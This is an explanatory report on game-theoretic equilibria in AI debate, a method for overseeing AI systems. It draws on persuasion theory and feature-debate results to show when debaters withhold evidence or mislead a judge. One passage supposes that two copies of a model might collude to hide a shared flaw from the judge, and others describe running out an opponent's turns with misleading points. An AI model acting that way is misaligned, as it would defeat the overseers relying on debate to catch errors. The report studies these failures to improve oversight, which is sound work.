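# Equilibria in AI debate when an opponent can add evidence

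## How AI debate works and what it means to add evidence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict decides which debater earns a reward in training. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems whose work is too complex for people to inspect directly. Ordinary human ratings fail on such work because a rater who cannot see the flaw in an answer rewards the flawed answer. In a debate, a second system earns its reward by pointing out the flaw.

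*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game, and much of the later theory studies it using game theory. Researchers usually ask how the debaters will play once training has made them good at the game, and whether the judge will then reach the right verdict. But the rules also limit who may speak, how often and about what, so even when both debaters play as well as the rules permit, one may end the debate with an undisclosed fact that would have changed the judge's mind.

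### The 2018 game

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. After training, the system can give its answer without running the debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) still describes the game in much the same way, as two debaters producing alternating arguments for a human judge.

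Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when a debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport.

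The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope well-trained debaters will settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also prove results about idealised judges and debaters, but offer these as analogies.

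"AI Safety via Debate" describes an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole image each named a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. A good part of that advantage came from a rule that the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

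Human judges, unlike a digit classifier, can be swayed by jargon. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by padding them or filling them with technical language. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. This is a real problem for the central claim, but the test is incomplete because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to respond to the rewriting. They also kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

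### Facts, claims and attacks

Debaters can do several different things with a turn, and only some of them give the judge new evidence.

A debater can disclose a fact that the judge is able to check, such as a pixel, a quoted passage or a dated document. Irving and colleagues insist that such evidence must be impossible to fake, because two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) builds the same condition into its model by letting the true state of the world limit which arguments a debater can make. In its example, a politician asks two opposed economists for four historical cases each on the effects of raising the minimum wage, and checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that does not support their stated side loses immediately. Disclosure can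 still mislead, since each economist picks the four most helpful cases and omits the rest.

Debate seems to help largely through disclosure in at least one family of experiments, where the debaters can read a text and the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage over advice from a single AI system in these tasks to its showing the judge passages of the hidden text.

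A debater can also make a claim that the judge cannot check directly but the opponent could challenge. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the judge has to decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Alice, who argues for the cat, says, "The center of this small rectangle is the cat's green eye." A debater can attack an earlier argument too. When Bob says the green patch is a blade of grass, Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle.

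Here, adding evidence means giving the judge a statement, such as a disclosed fact, that the judge can check or treats as verified. A bare claim does not qualify. Neither does an attack on an opponent's reasoning, because it changes how much weight the judge gives to existing material. But many attacks also include a fact. Bob's remark about expedited passports is a rebuttal, and it is also evidence if the judge can look up the processing time.

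Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use "evidence" more loosely in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They suppose that the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the correct published papers on it support it, and they call each statement about a single paper a piece of supporting evidence. In this report, such a statement remains a claim until somebody checks the paper.

A claim can also become evidence when the opponent could disprove it but doesn't. In the cat-and-dog game, each debater may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. If Bob leaves the pixel hidden, the judge can take Alice's claim as true. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use similar reasoning to leave lies about basic facts out of their model, because a debater gains nothing from a lie that the opponent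 can point out and the judge can test and punish. This reasoning assumes that the opponent has a turn left. If Alice makes the claim in the last statement of the debate, the judge can't infer anything from Bob's silence.

### What an equilibrium is

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines it as one choice for every point at which the player might have to decide. A debater's strategy therefore specifies what to say after anything the opponent could say.

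A player's best response is the strategy that gains them the most, given what the others do. If Alice always opens with Alaska and raises the passport objection to any foreign destination, Bob's best response is to propose Bali and then bring up the expedited service.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose that in a very short debate, Alice names one destination, then Bob names one, and the judge can reliably tell which of two destinations is better. If Alice names the best one, Bob has no winning reply and Alice has no reason to change, so the debaters are in equilibrium. If Alice names the second best, Bob can win by naming the best, and Alice would then want to switch.

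The value of a zero-sum game is the result that each side can guarantee against the strongest opposition. Suppose that the debaters each show the judge one document, at the same moment, and that Alice's chances of winning are these:

| | Bob shows the invoice | Bob shows the email |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shows the lab report | 60% | 70% |
| Alice shows the witness statement | 40% | 80% |

Alice secures at least 60% by showing the lab report, whereas the witness statement could bring her as little as 40%. Bob holds Alice to at most 60% by showing the invoice, whereas the email could let her reach 80%. The two guarantees meet at 60%, so that is the value of the game. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* credits this reasoning, the minimax rule, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In some games the guarantees meet only if the players choose at random between their options,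 and the value is then an average. Kovařík and Carey point out that each player's expected payoff is the same in every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. This result covers only the debaters' payoffs, and the judge can still end up with quite different documents in different equilibria.

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last move. It applies when the players move one at a time and see everything that has happened so far. In the holiday debate, Bob's last statement, about expedited passports, defeats Alice's objection. Alice should therefore expect the objection to fail and Bali to beat Alaska, so she should not have opened with Alaska.

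In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will see it and play a best response. For example, Alice might write software that Bob reviews. Alice commits to an approach to writing and defending the code, and Bob then learns to find the faults that approach produces. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of equilibrium because its method constructs a suitable follower only after the leader's strategy is in place.

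The guarantee is only that Bob has a winning reply to every dishonest Alice, and he may need a different, complicated reply to each. Li and colleagues contrast this with a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does, and which they expect training to find more reliably. If honesty is dominant, Bob can use the same honest strategy against every Alice.

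### Equilibrium and a stable verdict

None of these definitions mentions evidence the debaters hold back or never get to use. A small invented example shows why this matters.

Alice argues that a contractor delivered some pumps on time, and Bob argues that it didn't. Alice speaks first, and each debater may disclose one document before the debate closes. The judge takes documents at face value, finds against Alice if nothing proves delivery, and finds for her if there is proof of delivery and no sign of a missed deadline.

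Alice discloses a delivery note dated 4 March. Bob discloses the contract, which sets a deadline of 1 March, so the judge finds that the pumps came late. Alice also has a signed amendment moving the deadline to 8 March, but she has no turn left to disclose it.

Neither debater made a mistake. If Alice had disclosed the amendment instead of the delivery note, the judge would have seen no proof of delivery, and Bob could have won by saying nothing. Bob has already won, so he has no reason to change anything. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the verdict is wrong and one more page of evidence would reverse it.

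A verdict is stable if no debater who wants to change it could do so with the evidence available to them. To test this, we can imagine reopening the finished debate for anything either debater could still disclose. The pump verdict fails this test. Equilibrium is a much narrower test, because it only rules out profitable changes of strategy among the moves the rules allow. The question is then under which rules and judges a debate in equilibrium also ends in a stable verdict.

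Evidence can be missing from a debate for several reasons. The rules may exclude it. In the debates that Liu and colleagues used, debaters could reinterpret earlier evidence in their closing rebuttals but could not introduce new evidence. The length limit may also exclude it, as it did for Alice. Or a debater may not have learned in training to look for the amendment or to see why it mattered. In that case the rules allowed the document, and the debaters may seem to have settled on their strategies only because neither has found a better one.

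The stopping rule in the holiday example comes close to requiring a stable verdict, since the debate continues until a debater gives up on changing the judge's mind. The formal game in the same paper instead ends after a set number of statements, which is an important difference.

The debaters' goals also matter. In the 2018 game, they choose their own answers and may agree. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assign each debater a statement and forbid it to concede, so one side has an incentive to overturn the verdict even when it is sound. A verdict that holds up against such an opponent has been tested harder than one both debaters agreed on from the start.

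A stable verdict can still be false. If nobody holds the amendment, the verdict against the contractor is stable but wrong. The same can happen when a judge misreads the evidence. The definition also concerns only evidence, so it does not cover the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured, which came from presentation while the facts of each story stayed the same.

### Single-move and multi-stage protocols

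A protocol is the set of rules for a debate. In a single-move protocol, each debater speaks at most once and nobody answers a reply. The pump case is an example because Bob answers Alice but Alice cannot answer Bob. Heckett and Conitzer's economists also follow a single-move protocol, since they submit their cases at the same time and neither answers the other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with feedback from AI models, uses an extreme version in which the judge reads only Alice's solution to a problem. Bob says nothing and wins if the solution is incorrect.

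In a multi-stage protocol, the debaters see earlier moves and can answer them over several turns. Liu and colleagues used six turns, in which the two sides first presented facts, then argued from them, and finally rebutted each other. A protocol with several turns therefore does not necessarily let debaters add evidence late.

The mathematical distinction between simultaneous and multi-round debate is not sharp. Heckett and Conitzer note that one can rewrite a debate of many rounds as a game with a single simultaneous move, by having each debater choose a complete plan at the outset, though the rewritten game can be enormously larger. In practice, the important difference is whether a debater can see what the opponent discloses before deciding what to disclose.

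If Alice gets one more turn in the pump case, she discloses the amendment, the judge finds for the contractor, and Bob has nothing left to disclose. But suppose Bob also has a site log, which records that the pumps delivered on 4 March were the wrong model and that the right ones came on 12 March. The pumps really were late, but a three-turn debate ends with Alice's amendment, before Bob can use both the contract and the log. The extra turn then replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.

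## When no debater would gain by revealing more

In the pump case, Alice and Bob run out of turns before they run out of documents. The economics paper *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) studies what happens without such a limit. In its model, several senders, who correspond to the debaters, want to influence a receiver, who corresponds to the judge. Nobody knows the right answer at the start, but everyone shares the same estimate of how likely each answer is, called the prior.

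The senders pick their tests simultaneously and at no cost. (Gentzkow and Kamenica call each test a "signal", which works much like a lab test.) The judge sees which tests were picked and the results, updates its probabilities correctly, and acts on them. A sender can't fake a result. It can pick a test that errs in its favour, but the judge knows the error rates and allows for them.

The judge's possible beliefs after a test must average out to the prior. If the judge starts at a 30% chance of guilt and a test might raise that to 50%, it must also sometimes lower it below 30%. Choosing a test therefore amounts to choosing how to split the prior into several possible beliefs that average out to it.

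### Unimprovable beliefs

A sender can add to what the others reveal but cannot take it away. More precisely, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that whatever the other senders reveal, a sender can bring about any outcome that is more informative, and only those outcomes. An outcome is more informative if it splits the judge's beliefs further.

The sender's value function is a curve that plots the sender's payoff (vertical axis) against the judge's belief (horizontal axis). If the sender adds information that splits a belief into two others, its expected payoff is the height of the straight line joining the curve's points at those two beliefs, measured at the original belief. The sender gains from the split if the line is above the curve at that point.

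The concave closure gives, for each belief, the highest expected payoff the sender can get by splitting that belief. It is the smallest concave function that never falls below the value function. The sender would like the judge to learn more wherever the closure lies above the value function. If the two are equal at a belief, no further information would help the sender, and *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) calls that belief unimprovable for that sender.

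Their main result is that, with two or more senders, a set of beliefs with the right average can arise in equilibrium if and only if each belief in it is unimprovable for every sender. If some belief were improvable for one sender, that sender would add a test that splits it. Conversely, if every belief is unimprovable for every sender, it is an equilibrium for them all to run the same test, the one that produces those beliefs. No sender can remove information by dropping the test, because the others still run it, and no sender wants to add any. The result covers only equilibria in which senders don't randomise between tests.

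This lets us look at each sender separately, find the beliefs it would not try to change, and then see which of those beliefs all the senders share. An unimprovable belief is also similar to a stable verdict, except that it concerns tests whose results nobody knows yet, so a sender may want to add a test that could hurt its case.

### A prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Gentzkow and Kamenica's example is a criminal trial. The prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge convicts if the probability is 0.5 or above after seeing the evidence. Whatever the truth, the prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer wants an acquittal.

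A prosecutor with no opponent would pick a test that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 after an incriminating result and 0 after a clear one. The test incriminates 60% of defendants, and the judge convicts them all, though half are innocent. The judge is still reasoning correctly, since 0.5 is the right probability and is just enough to convict.

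A defence lawyer can undo nearly all of this by adding information. Suppose the lawyer adds a test that splits the belief of 0.5 into 0.49 and 1. The test proves a few defendants guilty beyond doubt and lowers the belief about the others in that group to just below the threshold. The prosecutor can answer by splitting 0.49 into 0 and 0.5, and the defence can then split 0.5 again. The lawyers choose only once in Gentzkow and Kamenica's game, so this exchange only illustrates why they can't settle on anything in between.

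| | Belief 0 | Belief 0.49 or 0.5 | Belief 1 | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's first test | 40% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Defence's answer | 40% | 58.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Prosecutor's second test | 41.2% | 57.6% | 1.2% | 58.8% |
| Defence's second answer | 41.2% | 56.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| In the limit | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Each exchange settles a few more cases for good, and in the limit the judge knows the truth about everybody. But this is slow, and about half of the doubtful cases remain after 17 exchanges. If the defence instead splits 0.5 into 0.499 and 1, it saves even more clients in the short run, but halving the number of doubtful cases takes more than 170 exchanges. The defence has no exact best response here, because there is no largest number below 0.5.

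Comparing the two sides' unimprovable beliefs gives the answer without this arithmetic. The prosecutor can't gain by revealing more when the judge's probability of guilt is 0, because no test can change it, or when it is at least 0.5, because the judge already convicts. Between 0 and 0.5, the prosecutor gains by splitting the judge's belief. The defence can't gain when the probability is below 0.5, because the judge already acquits, or when it is 1, because no test can change it. Only 0 and 1 are unimprovable for both sides, so full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome, and the judge convicts exactly the 30% who are guilty.

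The example depends on the two lawyers having no shared interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica change it so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only question is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both lawyers want to keep the answer from terrorist groups, which would use it to plan their training. When the lawyers give this shared concern a moderate weight (16, on a scale where 4 makes no difference and at 25 neither lawyer reveals anything), the overlap becomes 0 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 1. There is then an equilibrium in which the lawyers leave the judge with a belief of 0.25 in nine cases out of ten and 0.75 in the tenth, so the judge never learns the truth.

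Full revelation is still an equilibrium in the terrorist's trial, as it is in any game of this kind with at least two senders. If your opponent reveals everything, nothing you do changes the outcome, so you may as well reveal everything too. This holds even if every sender would prefer silence. Knowing that a debate has an equilibrium with full revelation is therefore little reassurance unless it is the only equilibrium.

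### Evidence that only one side can reveal

Both lawyers in the trial can run any test they like. In their 2016 revision of *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica ask how much of this freedom the senders need. They require the available tests to be Blackwell-connected, a term based on David Blackwell's ranking of information. This means that, whatever the others reveal, each sender can produce alone any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together.

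The condition holds when senders share a file of facts and each may disclose as many of them as it likes. It also holds when each sender can repeat the same experiment any number of times. It fails if there is a cap on the number of repeats, because two senders together can then show more than either could alone.

In the revised paper's opening example of what can go wrong, two companies each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half do so only if that drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can stay silent or let customers find out whether its own drug works well for them, but it can't reveal anything about its rival's. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

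| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 discloses | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. A company that discloses alone wins over the cautious customers for whom its drug works, but 80% of the customers who always buy then choose its rival. Both companies therefore stay silent, although both would sell more if both disclosed. If they could test each other's drugs, company 1 would test company 2's drug and reveal the results, raising its share from 25% to 40%, and silence would no longer be an equilibrium.

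Both companies would still stay silent in a zero-sum game, where they have no common interest in finding new customers. Suppose every customer always buys one drug or the other. If both companies stay silent or both disclose, they split the market equally. If only one discloses, it gets 20% of the market. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so making the debaters opponents isn't enough to make them disclose when each can reveal only its own secrets.

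Gentzkow and Kamenica show that only the most informative outcomes can be equilibria if the senders have the same tests, the tests are Blackwell-connected, and the game is strictly zero-sum, meaning that no two outcomes leave every sender indifferent. The pump case gives a simple version of the reasoning. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same file, containing the delivery note, the contract, the amendment and the site log, and each can submit as much of it as they like, once and at the same time. The whole file shows that the pumps were late. Bob can guarantee a win by submitting all of it, since Alice can't remove anything he submits, so he wins in every equilibrium.

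No debater needed a second turn for this. The extra turns in the pump debate mattered because each debater could disclose only one document at a time. Some documents may still go undisclosed if they don't change who wins, but the verdict will match the one the whole file supports.

### Independent tests

In the trial, the defence's added test applied to exactly the cases in which the prosecutor's test had left the judge at 0.5. Two laboratories that work separately can't coordinate their results like that. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, therefore study senders whose tests are independent, meaning that once you know the truth, knowing the result of one test doesn't help you predict the result of the other.

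They find that full revelation still happens in every equilibrium for nearly all zero-sum payoffs. Any sender can guarantee itself the payoff from full revelation by revealing everything. Because the game is zero-sum, neither of two senders can get more than that in equilibrium. The result then follows if a sender who leaves the judge in doubt gives the opponent a way to do better.

Suppose the defence runs a test that sometimes clears an innocent defendant completely but otherwise gives an inconclusive result. The inconclusive result most favourable to the defence divides the odds of guilt by ten. The prosecutor can respond with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and one in 24 innocent ones. An incriminating result multiplies the odds of guilt by 24, so the judge's probability of guilt stays above 0.5 even after the defence's best inconclusive result. The judge then convicts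 every guilty defendant and a few innocent ones, so the prosecutor wins more than 30% of the time and the defence would have done better to reveal everything.

Full revelation is not guaranteed when every sender's payoff is linear, meaning that it changes in a straight line with the judge's belief. A test may then raise or lower the judge's belief, but it leaves each sender's expected payoff the same. Every sender is therefore indifferent to every test, and silence is an equilibrium too. Ravindran and Cui show that full revelation is guaranteed only if, for every pair of possible truths, at least one sender's payoff is nonlinear as the judge's belief moves between them.

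Linear payoffs may be rare in economics, but an AI developer could easily create them by setting each debater's reward equal to the probability that the judge gives to its answer. A debater that is unsure of the truth would then expect the same reward from any test. If the judge must instead name a winner, the reward jumps at 50% and this indifference disappears. A debater that already knows the answer isn't indifferent under either scheme, because it knows which way the evidence will push the judge.

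A judge who chooses from a short list of verdicts needs to learn only enough to pick the best one. Ravindran and Cui show that, outside special cases with ties, the judge learns this much in every equilibrium. They also find that this result can fail if the senders have only a very limited set of tests, and that it holds for fewer kinds of payoff when they move in sequence.

### How much of this applies to AI debate

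These results give a very strong guarantee because they hold in every equilibrium and require only one move. They depend on rich and truthful evidence, equal access to it, commitment to tests chosen in advance, and a Bayesian judge with unlimited attention. AI debate meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Truthfulness is the easiest to arrange, because the rules can require evidence that the judge can check. But much of what AI debaters produce is argument, such as a claim that a proof step is valid or that some code is safe. The theorems don't cover such claims, because a sender in these models can show only results whose reliability the judge knows.

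Richness is more doubtful. Real evidence comes in discrete pieces, and nobody can commission a document that moves the judge's belief from 0.5 to exactly 0.49 or 1. This may matter less than it seems, because Gentzkow and Kamenica's revised paper shows that a fixed collection of facts can be rich enough if both sides can disclose any of them. But if the collection is incomplete, the most informative outcome reveals only the facts it contains, and the verdict can still be wrong.

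Equal access looks plausible when the debaters are two copies of the same model reading the same files. It looks much less plausible when one debater wrote the software under discussion, has search tools that the other lacks, or is better at finding evidence. A debater that can't find the amendment is in the same position as one that isn't allowed to disclose it.

Length limits break the condition even for identical debaters. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters revealed six pixels between them, so neither could show the classifier the whole image. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a similar problem with two food companies, only one of which sells genetically modified food and wants the public to know more about its safety. If that company can do unlimited research, it reveals everything. If each company's research is limited, that company reveals as much as its own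 limit allows, the other reveals nothing, and the public gets half of the evidence the two could have provided.

Like the lawyers in the terrorist's trial, two copies of one model might share an aim besides winning, such as hiding a flaw they have in common. There may then be things that neither wants the judge to know. A zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the debaters have learned to pursue that reward.

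Commitment is the least natural assumption. The senders choose their tests before they know the results, and the judge sees the results whatever they are. An AI debater usually reads the file first and then decides what to show. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that the equilibrium outcomes stay the same if senders see their results privately and may withhold them, as long as they can prove what the results were. But in that game, a sender who has found nothing can prove that too. Bob can show the judge a contract, but he can't prove that he has no amendment to it. A judge who treats silence as a sign of guilt will therefore sometimes punish a debater who has nothing to hide.

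Opponents with equal access can partly fix this, because each can disclose what the other is hiding. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1986 result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts for senders who already have verifiable information. If, for each possible truth, some sender wants the judge to know it, full revelation is the only equilibrium. Two debaters who both know the answer and argue for opposite verdicts fit this description fairly well, if the one arguing for the correct verdict can prove it. Ravindran and Cui also allow senders some private information at the start and still get full revelation for nearly all payoffs. But they assume that this information never makes a sender almost certain, which fits poorly with a debater that has read a text the judge can't see.

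Even where the conditions hold, the debaters have to find the equilibrium. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that when senders have independent tests, computing a best response is NP-hard, even against a single opponent and even approximately. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in a reasonable time. The proof uses many possible truths and many possible actions, so it doesn't establish whether the problem is also hard for a simple yes-or-no verdict.

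Making the game zero-sum wouldn't remove this difficulty, since a best response depends only on a sender's own payoff and what the opponent does. Revealing everything takes no clever computation, so a debater whose side the full evidence supports always has a safe option. But equilibrium rules out partial disclosure because an opponent would exploit it. If the opponent can't work out how, the debater has no such reason to reveal more.

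The model probably differs most from AI debate in its judge. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume a judge who processes everything without effort, so no sender can obscure another's messages with useless ones. Liu and colleagues found that padding and technical language swayed human judges, though neither should affect the judge in the model.

Full revelation is a strange goal for AI debate because it means giving the judge everything relevant, which for a large piece of software could be millions of lines of code. Debate is meant for judges who can't read that much, and these theorems don't establish which part such a judge would see.

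## Equilibrium when the debate must stop

Opposed debaters have good reason to reveal everything if they can, but a judge with limited time has to stop them sooner. Kovařík and Carey study this problem with a simple model called feature debate, in which both debaters know the whole truth and neither can lie. The only obstacle is a fixed limit on the number of facts the judge will hear.

### The rules of feature debate

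A world in this model is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A feature could be the brightness of a pixel, or it could be 0 or 1 to record the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract sets a deadline. The judge asks for the value of a function f of the features, and this value is also between 0 and 1. If the question is whether the pumps came late, f is 1 in the worlds where they did and 0 in the others. For other questions, f can be a probability or measure the degree to which something is true.

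The game has five steps:

1. Chance selects a world from a prior distribution that the judge knows, and both debaters see all of its features.
2. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, at the same moment as the other.
3. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then alternate, and on each turn a debater discloses one feature that nobody has disclosed before. After N rounds, the judge has heard 2N features.
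4. The judge works out the posterior mean of f. This is the average of f over all the worlds that match the disclosed features, weighted by how likely each world was at the start.
5. Each debater scores the opponent's distance from this mean minus its own. The answer with the higher score becomes the verdict.

Suppose Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.5, and the judge's final mean is 0.7. Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.2, so Alice scores 0.1, Bob scores −0.1, and the verdict is 0.8.

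Each debater picks the features that help it, but this judge doesn't account for that. Its calculation would be correct if the debaters had chosen features without looking at them.

Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth-promoting in a given world if, in every Nash equilibrium, every exchange that can occur leads to a verdict within ε of the truth. They call the debate ε-truth-promoting in general if this holds in every world the prior allows. They also define a weaker version that requires only the average error to be at most ε. When ε is 0, they call the debate truth-promoting.

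The main definition is strict, because even one bad equilibrium in one rare world violates it. Later theory has also moved towards guarantees of this kind. Li and colleagues want honesty to be the best policy on every question, whereas a guarantee that holds only on average would allow dishonesty on a small fraction of questions.

### Which answers are optimal

Once both debaters have given their answers, the one with the higher answer wants the judge's final mean to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. Each discloses features accordingly, and backward induction gives the result. There are two cases, depending on who speaks first:

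- L = max min max min … of the judge's final mean, when the debater pushing upwards speaks first.
- H = min max min max … of the judge's final mean, when the debater pushing downwards speaks first.

Each "max" or "min" stands for one turn, in which a debater picks the feature that serves it best given the turns still to come. L can't be greater than H, because the debater who speaks second sees each of the opponent's choices before responding.

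Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. For example, suppose L is 0.4, H is 0.7, Bob answers 0.5 and Alice answers 0.6. If Alice speaks second, she pushes the mean up to 0.7 and scores 0.1. If she speaks first, Bob pulls the mean down to 0.4 and she scores −0.1, so her average score over the two orders is zero.

If Alice instead answers 0.8, she scores 0.1 when she speaks second and −0.3 when she speaks first. She loses 0.1 on average, which is how far her answer lies outside the range. Any answer outside the range loses on average to any answer inside it, so both debaters stay inside. Within the range, they have no reason to prefer one answer to another.

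This reasoning doesn't depend on the true answer, which may lie anywhere inside or outside the range. The debate's worst error in a given world is therefore the distance from the true answer to L or H, whichever is further away.

### The advantage of speaking last

If both debaters give optimal answers, the one who speaks second scores the difference between the two answers. With answers of 0.6 and 0.5, the second speaker wins by 0.1, whichever debater that is. Drawing the speaking order at random makes the game fair on average, but it also makes the verdict random.

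If the speaking order is fixed and known in advance, the second speaker does best by tossing a coin between the extreme answers L and H (0.4 and 0.7 in the example). The first speaker does best by answering halfway between them, at 0.55, but still loses by 0.15, so the verdict is always L or H.

Kovařík and Carey suggest using the advantage of speaking last as a warning sign. If reversing the order of speaking changes the scores a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because the worst error is at least half the distance between L and H. For example, if 0.4 wins in one order and 0.7 in the other, at least one of those verdicts is at least 0.15 from the truth.

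This test is easy to run because nobody needs to know the right answer. But two debaters who give the same answer will score zero in either order, however wide the range is. A designer can avoid this by assigning them the answers 0 and 1. Reversing the order then moves the judge's final mean from one end of the range to the other.

The more serious limitation is that a debate passes the test perfectly when L and H are equal, even if both are wrong by a large amount. With human judges, the first speaker may also gain from framing the question, which could hide an advantage that the last speaker has.

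### How many rounds are enough

N rounds are enough if f depends on at most N features. Either debater can then disclose all the relevant features alone, so neither can stop the other from showing the judge the truth. L and H both equal the true answer, and the debate is truth-promoting. The pump question depends on four documents, so four rounds would settle it.

If f depends on N+1 features, one more than the guarantee covers, the error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. For some questions, the average error is 1/2. Kovařík and Carey prove this with deliberately awkward questions, but each resembles a problem that could arise in an ordinary debate.

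A true claim may take many turns to prove, while a false one may take only one turn to refute. Suppose a proof has twenty steps and is sound only if every step is. The judge thinks each step has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others. Alice defends the proof and has ten turns. If all twenty steps are sound, she can show that ten of them are, while Bob uses his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge's estimate ends at 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so both debaters should answer 0.35 even though the truth is 1.

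The order of speaking makes no difference here, so the warning sign doesn't appear. The debate is poor at confirming sound proofs, but the average error is fairly small because the judge expects only 12% of such proofs to be sound. In the other 88%, Bob can point to a bad step and the verdict is exactly right.

Reaching the maximal error of 1 requires a more extreme example. Kovařík and Carey let features take any value between 0 and 1 and ask whether N+1 of them are all exactly 1. The judge assigns probability 0 to any undisclosed feature being exactly 1, so the estimate stays at 0 until Alice has disclosed all N+1. If each feature were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge would end at 1/2, because only one feature would still be in doubt.

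### Verdicts that swing until the end

A question built on exclusive-or produces a large error in every world. For example, suppose a lamp has seven switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing six of them doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the seventh. In a debate of six rounds, either debater can keep the judge at 0.5 by never mentioning a switch. The only optimal answer is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5 because the lamp is either on or off.

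The judge in that debate at least knows that the question is open. Now suppose that the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, when in fact all seven are up, and the debate has three rounds. If every disclosure concerns a switch, the judge's probability that the lamp is on changes like this:

| Switches disclosed | Probability that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 94% |
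| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 6 | 1% |

Each time, the judge assumes that no more switches are up, becomes confident, and is then surprised. After six disclosures, the judge is 99% sure that the lamp is off, but it is on. The last debater to speak decides the verdict, because at least two switches are still undisclosed at that point. That debater can reveal one to reverse the judge's view, or mention something irrelevant to leave that view unchanged. In this case, reversing the order of speaking would expose the problem immediately.

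A world with all seven switches up would be very rare if the judge's prior were accurate. But Kovařík and Carey point out that swinging back and forth might become normal if the judge is biased. A judge who wrongly believes that switches are hardly ever up would do this even in ordinary worlds.

The pump verdict swings in the same way, with each new document reversing it until the file runs out.

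### Using up the other side's turns

A debater can also win by raising true but misleading points that take longer to answer than to make. Suppose Bob shows that the person who signed for the pumps had resigned in February. This looks bad for Alice, but the man had come back in March as a temporary worker. To prove it, Alice needs both a payroll record and the gate log for the day he signed, so it takes her two turns to answer a point that Bob made in one.

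If Alice has ten turns and needs six for her main case, three objections like this are enough to beat her. Answering them takes another six turns, so she needs twelve in total. She can leave an objection unanswered, but the judge will then believe it.

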